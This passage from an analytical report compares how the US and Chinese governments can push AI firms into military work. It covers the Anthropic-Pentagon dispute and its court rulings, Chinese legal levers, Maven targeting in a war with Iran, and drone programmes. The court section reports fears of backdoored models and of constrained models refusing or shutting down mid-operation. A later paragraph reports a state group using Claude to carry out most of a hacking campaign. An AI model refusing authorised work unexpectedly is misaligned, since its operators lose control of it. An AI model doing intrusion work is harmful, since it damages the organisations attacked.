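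Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. These threats conflict, since the government would be calling the company a danger in one case and indispensable in the other. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

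The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to switch and expected Anthropic to keep supplying Claude in the meantime. Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain-risk determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

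### One ruling for each side

Hegseth relied on two laws that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued on 9 March in both San Francisco and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It won in San Francisco on 27 August and lost in Washington on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | San Francisco (Judge Rita Lin) | D.C. Circuit majority (Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao) |
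|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, which warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model is a fixed copy that the company can't reach, alter or switch off. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models and said the problem was trust. Lin noted that the memo repeatedly cited Anthropic's statements to the press. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, which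 the First Amendment forbids. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's decision depended largely on the word "manipulate", which appears alongside "sabotage" in the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued that the definition covers only people with hostile intentions. The majority read the word in its neutral sense of skilfully operating or controlling something, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology industry association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The laws' wording also helps to explain the split, since the 2010 provision concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 law refers to "any person".

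Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

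This worry is reasonable, but it also applies to OpenAI and Google, which train their models to refuse some requests too. Nobody can fully predict when such a model will refuse. The one refusal that the San Francisco record describes in detail happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency that was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government version. Anthropic differed from the Pentagon's other suppliers mainly in the contract terms it insisted on.

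Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law against "nefarious actors" who rely on deception. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. Her objection has merit, because software companies routinely and openly limit what customers may do with their products. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records point to a narrower purpose.

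The Pentagon's supporters answer that the military can't plan reliably if a supplier can refuse some uses on moral grounds. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. His argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin said it could do, but a weaker reason to bar a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude for its accounts.

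Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

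Until then both rulings stand. The government told the appeals court that the two designations are distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Claude therefore remains barred from the Pentagon's systems, while civilian agencies may use it. Government lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's total boycott early in the San Francisco case. They said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

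### What the refusal cost each side

Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have cost Anthropic little, since its agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.6 per cent of the company's expected revenue.

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most that the Pentagon contract could pay in a year. Most of the difference comes from the pressure on other customers. More than 100 businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons.

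These estimates come from a company that needed to show serious harm to win its case. Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began, so much of the predicted loss may never have happened. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, it described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

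The Pentagon's main loss was time. Palantir had built parts of the Maven Smart System with Anthropic's tools and had to remove those tools, as Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported. American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that it would take more than a month just to start replacing it there, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A new model has to pass security reviews before it reaches a classified network. Scientific American points out that operators also have to learn which mistakes the new model tends to make, because experience with Claude's mistakes doesn't carry over.

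An internal memo of 5 March gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which made the deadline 1 September. The Pentagon narrowly missed it. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Michael didn't explain how he measured the 90 per cent, and the remaining tenth may have included the hardest cases.

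The government also still wanted Anthropic's best work. In April, a month after the Pentagon had declared the company an unacceptable danger, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. NASA and the Pentagon's own National Security Agency then reportedly began to use it, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Officials still disagreed in September, when a Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

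### Competition instead of coercion

Anthropic never dropped its two bans, and no official forced it to. An American company can therefore refuse the Pentagon, at least in part, and survive. But the episode has probably made refusal less attractive to other companies. A start-up with one large defence customer probably lacks the revenue and lawyers that let Anthropic afford two lawsuits against the government.

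Anthropic also objected to only two uses out of hundreds, and was willing to help with cyberattacks and intelligence. The dispute is good evidence of how the government treats a supplier that wants to keep some control over its product, but weaker evidence of how it treats a company that wants nothing to do with the military. Many American AI companies have never sought a defence contract, and the Pentagon has not punished them for it.

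One company's refusal to supply the armed forces does serious damage only when that company is far ahead of the rest. If the next-best model is 95 per cent as useful to them, for example, they lose 5 per cent of the first model's value, plus the expense of switching. If every leading developer refused together, the armed forces would have to fall back on open-weight models, which no developer can withhold, and the loss might be 20 or 30 per cent.

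In February 2026 no company was far enough ahead of its rivals for the Pentagon to depend on it. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had "never raised" such concerns, and OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day of Hegseth's deadline. The Pentagon got what it wanted from Anthropic's rivals without compelling any of them. The argument for an authoritarian advantage depends on companies refusing military work unless the state coerces them, but a state with several capable suppliers competing for the work needs only one to agree.

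It isn't clear how much the Pentagon conceded to get that agreement. OpenAI's contract includes some limits on the same two subjects, but Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon conceded nothing. If the limits do restrict the Pentagon, Anthropic's refusal may have made it easier for OpenAI to obtain them.

### The Defense Production Act and export controls

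The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. In March 2020, Trump used it to make General Motors build ventilators. Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain a frontier model for the armed forces, but neither he nor any president has done so.

It is uncertain whether the act would have worked against Anthropic. General Motors had to make a specified machine, whereas Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could have complied without any engineering, since the two bans were only written terms. If the Pentagon had also wanted a version of Claude trained to help with autonomous weapons, it would have needed months of good work from people who objected to the job. The trade-off between control and competence that Johansen and Kruck describe applies to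 this case as much as to a Chinese one.

Export controls have proved a more immediate power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither episode was a demand for military work, but a government that can take a company's best products off the market for 19 days has a lot of influence over that company in any other negotiation, even if no official mentions it.

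### What Chinese law allows

Commentators often cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law as proof that Chinese companies must obey the military. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law covers the PLA's intelligence branches as well as civilian ones. It has no exception for private companies and gives them no practical way to challenge a request.

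However, the law concerns intelligence work, so it is narrower than its reputation suggests. It plausibly obliges a cloud company to hand over a customer's files, but it is less clear that a robotics company would have to design a weapon. Huawei has long maintained that the law does not require it to build backdoors into its equipment, though foreign governments doubt that a Chinese company could rely on that reading if the security services disagreed.

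Two other laws go further. The National Security Law of 2015 obliges citizens and organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to security agencies, police and relevant military bodies. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 comes closest to a legal power to direct talent. Once the legislature's standing committee decides on mobilisation, the authorities can requisition civilian equipment and facilities, with compensation. They can also call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defence service, which could plausibly include work on software.

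The government would have to declare mobilisation before using those powers, which are reserved for a war or a grave crisis, and it has never ordered a national mobilisation under the law. The powers matter a great deal for estimating what China could do in the first months of a war over Taiwan, but very little for estimating how many engineers work for the PLA today.

The best-documented case of China's government punishing a technology company over security work involves a software flaw. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a dangerous weakness in Log4j, a program that millions of servers use, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. A new Chinese rule required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The ministry suspended the division from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it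 had not told the ministry promptly. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found that the ministry passes such reports to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The state therefore enforced a rule that lets it benefit from private engineers' work without hiring them, but the penalty was light and the case didn't involve building anything for the PLA.

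### Party committees, shareholdings and fines

Chinese officials rarely need to cite a law to get a company to cooperate. The Communist Party expects any company with at least three party members to have a party organisation, and by its own count about 73 per cent of private companies had one at the end of 2017. The party committee in a state-owned group takes part in major decisions. In a private company, the party organisation may do little more than arrange study sessions, or it may be how managers learn what officials want, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

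The state also buys small stakes with unusual rights, often called "golden shares". In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Funds linked to the internet regulator have taken similar stakes in parts of Alibaba. These stakes mainly help the government control news and video. There is no public evidence that a state-appointed director has steered a company into military work.

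China's technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022 showed how forcefully the government could act against companies. Regulators stopped the $37 billion share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Alibaba RMB 18.2 billion ($2.8 billion) and the ride-hailing company Didi about RMB 8 billion ($1.2 billion). Large Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

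None of these companies is known to have angered the government by refusing the PLA. The official complaints concerned monopoly, data security and financial risk. However, a dispute over loan data shows that Chinese companies could resist the state on a matter that affected their profits, but only until the state insisted. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent were declining to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. In September 2021, after the crackdown, Ant's consumer lending service said it would share credit data with the central bank.

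The crackdown also hurt the industry that the government wanted to direct. By February 2025, Xi was meeting publicly with Ma and other entrepreneurs to encourage them to invest. Because the leadership needs private companies for growth, it has a reason not to use all its power over them.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft rules would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' use of them through a website or app, and they would exempt technology that is already public. A licensing system would give companies that want to expand abroad another reason to keep officials happy, much as the June episode did for American developers, but it wouldn't require them to work for the PLA.

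The table separates what each government could do from what it is publicly known to have done.

| Power | What it allows | Known use on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| US supply-chain laws | Barring a supplier from Pentagon systems | The Pentagon barred Anthropic after it refused contract terms |
| US Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first | Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it but did not use it |
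| US export controls | Restricting the release of a model | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days, with no known link to military work |
| Chinese intelligence and security laws | Demanding help from companies and citizens | No public case of an order to build military AI |
| Chinese mobilisation law | Requisitioning equipment and calling up workers | None |
| Chinese party committees, golden shares and fines | Influencing or punishing managers | Many cases over content, competition and data, but none known over military work |

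On this evidence, only the American government is known to have punished an AI company over the terms of military work, but that is weak evidence of which government has more power. So much is known about the Anthropic dispute because the company could publish its refusal, sue the defence secretary and win in one court. A Chinese company would have far less chance of winning in court and good reason to keep quiet. If companies believe a government's threats, the government also never has to carry them out. The lack of known punishments in China could therefore mean that the government never coerces companies into military work or that its coercion always succeeds.

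### Chinese companies that keep their distance

Several well-known Chinese companies publicly avoid military work. DJI, the world's largest maker of small drones, says it opposes the use of its products in combat, and in April 2022 it suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine. Unitree, which makes walking robots, signed a pledge that year with Boston Dynamics and four other robotics companies not to put weapons on general-purpose robots. In 2024, the PLA took a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia. Observers identified it as a Unitree model, and the company said it does not sell to the military.

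These statements may be sincere, or companies may make them for foreign customers while selling to the PLA through intermediaries. Either way, they show that a Chinese company can publicly say it doesn't want to arm the PLA and face no obvious penalty. The PLA can also tolerate such statements because it can buy a commercial drone or robot from a dealer, just as its contractors can download a model from DeepSeek.

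Other companies have worked with the defence industry and later played down the connection. In 2018 Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, set up a joint laboratory on command and control technology with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group. Such links had become a liability by January 2024, when Baidu's shares fell by more than a tenth in a day after the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA laboratory had tested its own system on Baidu's Ernie chatbot. Baidu said it had no partnership with the laboratory, which could have used the public version of the chatbot.

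American sanctions are a large part of the reason. The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies", and the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what American companies may sell to the businesses on it. Tencent's shares fell about 7 per cent when the Pentagon listed it in January 2025, and Tencent called the listing a mistake. The phone maker Xiaomi sued over an earlier version of the Pentagon's list in 2021. An American judge found the evidence against Xiaomi thin, and the Pentagon removed the company from the list.

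The risk of sanctions should matter most to companies that depend on foreign customers or parts. In McFaul and colleagues' data, the average PLA contract won by a repeat private supplier was worth about $170,000. As a rough calculation, suppose a company has $100 million a year in sales that depend on foreign customers or parts. Assuming equal profit margins, a $170,000 contract is not worth taking if it raises the chance of losing a year of those sales by more than 0.17 percentage points. A company with no foreign sales and no need for American parts does not face this risk.

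This fits the pattern in the procurement notices, where small, little-known companies do much of the private sector's work for the PLA and the large internet companies hardly appear. The pattern isn't proof, because big companies may also find small contracts unattractive or do their military work in secret. But it implies that American sanctions reduce the share of China's best AI engineers working directly for the PLA, by giving their employers a commercial reason to avoid military work.

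Sanctions lose this effect once the United States has imposed them. The Commerce Department put Zhipu AI on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its research helped modernise China's military, which the company disputed. Zhipu had then already lost access to American technology, so it had less to fear from taking PLA contracts. iFlytek was put on the list in 2019 and later sold iFlytek Digital, the subsidiary that became a frequent PLA supplier. It may have sold the subsidiary to separate the military business from the rest, but its reasons are not public.

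The deterrent would be weakest in a war. If China attacked Taiwan, its technology companies would probably lose their American customers and suppliers whatever they did. Refusing to help the PLA would no longer protect foreign sales, so the companies would lose their main commercial reason for avoiding military work. The government could also declare mobilisation, which would increase its legal power over them.

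## Evidence from use: how much of the effort becomes working military AI

A government that has put engineers and money into military AI still has to get working systems to its forces, a step the first section called conversion. Outsiders can't measure conversion directly, but they can often tell which of four stages a system has reached: announced (it exists only in a statement or a plan), displayed (it has appeared at a parade or an airshow), exercised (troops have tried it in training), or used in combat. Of the two countries, only the United States is publicly known to have used military AI in combat.

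### Maven in the war with Iran

American forces relied heavily on AI in Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for the project that Google left in 2018. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence on one map.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an officer uses Maven. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. The officer picks a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

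Language models came later. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders could use Claude within Maven to list targets by type, rank them by importance, and draw up a new list after reading damage reports. The Pentagon has since moved Maven to other companies' models. Forces also used Grok in the strikes, according to a government court filing described in *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (Geo News, 2026). The government made the filing to defend the gas turbines at a giant data centre, so it had a reason to stress Grok's military importance.

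The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports a peak of about 20 billion tokens in one day, roughly 45 times the earlier peak. At the price of $5 per million tokens assumed in the section on cloud contracts, that day's use would cost $100,000. Classified computing probably costs more, but even at ten times the price, that day would cost less than one Tomahawk cruise missile, at around $2 million. Spending on language models is therefore a very poor measure of how much an army uses them.

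It is harder to say how much difference Maven made. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The 13,000 figure covers targets American forces struck, whether or not Maven found them, and planners had presumably listed many Iranian bases years earlier. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't explain the calculation.

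Training exercises provide better evidence. In 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to match the performance of the main targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Those 20 people weren't under fire and their networks weren't being jammed, so the hundredfold reduction in staff might be smaller in a war, but even a much smaller reduction would matter.

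AI also sped up work other than targeting. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited it with cutting the time needed to warn aircrews of Iranian threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

### Fast targeting and an unfinished war

Nine months after the first strikes, the United States had not won. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. By July the American commander had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven did what its designers intended, but its users couldn't bomb Iran into accepting American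 terms. A comparison of military AI should count Maven as effort that became a working system, without treating that success as a forecast of who wins a war.

On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Klare reports more than 170 deaths. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps didn't show that it had become a school. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, but other reports blamed too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

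Old maps caused mistakes like this long before AI. A fast system can still make them more likely by leaving less time to check each target. A rate of 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers can check targets at the same time, so each check may have taken much longer, but the Pentagon hasn't said how long.

There is also little evidence from earlier wars. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, dates Maven's first use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017 and finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified, so researchers can't separate the software's effect from changes in how often and where American forces attacked.

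### Replicator

The Pentagon has done worse with drones. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a program meant to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified, but if it was 500 and the target was 2,000, Replicator delivered a quarter of its target.

Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* gives several causes for Replicator's problems. Some of the systems the Pentagon chose were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Others had persistent faults, cost too much, or took too long to make. Replicator never obtained software that could command a large swarm of different types of drones. It also had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money from other programmes. One robot boat drifted away after its steering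 failed, according to DroneXL (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal. In late 2025 the Pentagon merged Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

Former officials judge Replicator more favorably. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that T.S. Allen, who directed the drone effort until a few months before the deadline, said it was on track when he left. Officials also pointed to thousands more drones on contract, according to MeriTalk. Supporters argue that the real aim was to change how the Pentagon buys technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). That may be true, but Replicator's leaders had also set a target number of drones and a deadline, and they missed both.

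Comparing whole countries hides differences between programs. Maven and Replicator came from the same department, under the same political system and much the same rules, yet Maven spread quickly and Replicator stalled. Adding a Maven user takes an account and some computing power, while adding a drone takes a motor, a battery and a place on a production line.

### What the PLA has shown

The Department of Defense's latest annual report on the PLA, published in December 2025, describes the AI features that Chinese arms makers advertised at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow as either "aspirational" or modest and narrow. Exhibits included a model of a fighter whose second crew member would control drones, and trucks for launching drones. China also advertised uncrewed systems that supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate with one another, but most still needed a person to fly them remotely, program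 fixed targets in advance or supply a lot of other input.

Critics have often accused the Pentagon of exaggerating the Chinese threat to win larger budgets, which makes this assessment more believable. But it covers 2024 and may be out of date, because DeepSeek has since released R1 and the PLA has begun asking suppliers for tools based on that model.

At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China displayed a newer generation of systems, including stealthy combat drones, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly beside piloted fighters, very large underwater drones, and four-legged robots. Many of them crossed Tiananmen Square on trucks, and the parade did not show whether, for example, an underwater drone could navigate for a week without help. Lawfare notes that armies from Saudi Arabia to North Korea hold parades to show off advanced weapons.

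China has got a little further with drone swarms. In September 2020 an institute of China Electronics Technology Group tested a truck that could launch 48 small attack drones from tubes. Launching many drones together is much easier than getting them to share out targets when some have crashed and an enemy is jamming the rest, and films of such tests rarely show the harder task. The Pentagon assesses that AI and uncrewed systems appear increasingly often in PLA exercises, partly because of lessons from Ukraine, but that the PLA is still working out its doctrine for using them.

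Hacking by Chinese groups is the clearest example of AI use in real operations. According to the Department of Defense, state-affiliated groups had used AI by 2024 to study networks, deceive people and refine their commands. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. These hackers may work for civilian intelligence rather than the PLA, and the group Anthropic described used an American model.

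| System | Country | Highest grade publicly reached |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System, with language models | United States | Used in combat |
| Replicator's drones | United States | Exercised, with hundreds delivered |
| Software to command large mixed swarms | United States | Announced |
| Uncrewed vehicles in PLA training | China | Exercised |
| Truck-launched swarms | China | Displayed, after a filmed test |
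| Uncrewed fighters and large underwater drones | China | Displayed |
| Language models for intelligence and command | China | Announced, in tenders |
| AI-assisted hacking | China | Used on real targets in peacetime |

The table favours the United States partly because the United States has repeatedly gone to war. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so none of its modern systems could have reached the top grade, however good they are.

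### An army without recent wars

PLA writers call the effect of long inactivity "peace disease". In *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) conclude that the PLA could struggle with dynamic targeting, which means finding, hitting and assessing unplanned targets. Maven is meant to help with this. They add that every PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, which could slow decisions in combat. If both officers have to agree before their unit fires a missile, software that finds the target in seconds may save very little time.

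Jones and colleagues drew partly on interviews with officers from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and other countries that deal with the PLA. These officers know things that desk analysts don't, but they mostly see Chinese forces in peacetime encounters.

Heath (2025) goes further in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, arguing that the PLA exists mainly to keep the party in power and that its ability to turn weapons into combat power "remains far from proven". By contrast, *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* (Culver, Czin and Hass, 2026) describes a technologically advanced and highly lethal force. These views are more compatible than they sound, because an army can have excellent weapons without knowing how well it would use them.

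### What PLA writers complain about

Chinese officers and engineers are open about many of the obstacles. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Their authors had four main worries:

- **Data:** The PLA has little data from real combat, and finds it hard to collect, manage and share the data it does have.
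- **Networks:** AI that depends on distant sensors is of little use if an enemy can jam or hack the links.
- **Testing:** The PLA lacks good ways to test AI systems and common standards for them.
- **Trust:** Commanders may be unwilling to rely on systems whose reasoning they can't follow.

A 2020 CSET review by Ryan Fedasiuk found that Chinese experts worried military AI could also upset strategic stability, for example by making a crisis harder to control.

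These criticisms are useful because the writers gain nothing from making the PLA look weak to foreigners, though they may have reason to overstate its weaknesses to their superiors. A researcher who wants money for a test range, for example, has to explain why the army needs one. Most of the articles in Bresnick's review also predate capable Chinese language models.

American officials make some of the same complaints. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said secure computing was one of the department's biggest challenges because it can't train models on secret data in commercial data centres. But the Pentagon now has plenty of combat data. Every strike on Iran left a record of what the software recommended, what officers decided and what the missile hit, and developers can use these records to correct their models. The PLA can't buy equivalent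 data, and simulations are only a partial substitute.

### The purged buyers

Some of the officials in charge of buying China's weapons have been accused of corruption. In July 2023 the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees procurement, publicly asked for reports of corruption going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, and the party expelled him for bribery in 2024. In December 2023 three senior executives of state-owned missile and arms companies lost their seats on a national advisory body. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, who had run procurement before Li.

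The official charges don't mention AI, and they may be incomplete, since Xi also uses corruption cases to remove people he distrusts. But Jones and colleagues list defective weapons, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records among the effects of corruption. False records are especially harmful to AI because a model trained on invented maintenance data will predict equipment failures badly.

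Even large-scale corruption would change the comparison only modestly. If corruption wasted a fifth of China's spending on military AI and the Pentagon wasted nothing, the share of defence spending that China would need to devote to military AI to match an American share of 2 per cent would rise from about 6 per cent to 7 per cent, by the first section's formula. The Pentagon also wastes money. It failed eight department-wide audits in a row from 2018 to 2025, although failing an audit shows poor records rather than theft.

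Fear of being purged may do more damage than the bribes. An officer who has watched three successive superiors disappear has good reason to choose an established state-owned supplier over an unknown start-up, even if the start-up has better software. But the purges might also work as intended and reduce corruption. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, emphasises that the Pentagon sees the PLA as still progressing towards its 2027 goals for a war over Taiwan, despite the disruption.

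### Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) and argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it first. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook other economies by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through many industries. It could do this because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. Similarly, Japan led in parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, but American businesses used computers more widely.

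In a separate article, Ding finds that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, which he calls a "diffusion deficit". He and Allan Dafoe studied how electricity changed armed forces and found that the change took decades, affected almost everything militaries did, and favoured countries with a strong civilian electrical industry.

If Ding is right, the number of elite researchers a government can direct to military AI matters less than people on both sides of the argument assume. Ten thousand competent engineers spread across an army's units would do more for it than a hundred brilliant ones in a secret laboratory. A government can't assemble that many by decree, as it could the hundred, because they have to come from universities and civilian companies over many years.

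The American record partly fits what Ding would advise. CSIS puts Maven's users at more than 20,000 in May 2025, and the number has since roughly quintupled to 100,000. More than half of the Pentagon's personnel have tried GenAI.mil. But Maven's users are still only about 3 per cent of the three million people the Pentagon wants to reach with GenAI.mil. Other parts of the department have moved slowly. Auditors found that the Navy had not fully carried out reforms of its uncrewed systems that it had identified in 2021 (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges Navy to Accelerate Robotic, Autonomous Systems Development*). The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

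PLA doctrine looks like a worse obstacle. According to the Department of Defense, the PLA issues doctrine in whole generations, the last two in 1999 and 2020, and its leaders have complained that they can't revise it as they learn. That will make it hard for the PLA to keep up with a technology that changes every few months. However, open-weight models are easy to copy between units, and the PLA's many short, cheap contracts let a lot of units experiment. The Chinese government is also trying to speed up adoption in the civilian economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, though officials may define adoption generously.

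Based on public evidence, American forces are spreading AI through their ranks faster than the PLA. But the PLA publishes no user numbers, and Ding's theory describes change over decades, so the comparison could look different by 2035.

### Drones and factories

The American lead in software could matter less in a war that uses up thousands of drones a day. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the motors, batteries and magnets in drones made by others. American law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with critical Chinese components, so its suppliers have fewer sources of parts.

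The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of its latest competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*), far more than Replicator delivered. But Ukraine says it made more than two million drones in 2024, and at that rate it would make 60,000 in about 11 days. Even the Pentagon's earlier, smaller orders ran late because components were scarce (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*).

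If military AI includes drones, as it does on the broad count, China's drone industry is the best case for a Chinese lead. The industry grew mainly by selling camera drones, so it owes little to the government's power to direct AI researchers. In wartime, though, the state could turn its factories over to the PLA, and the United States has no comparable factories.

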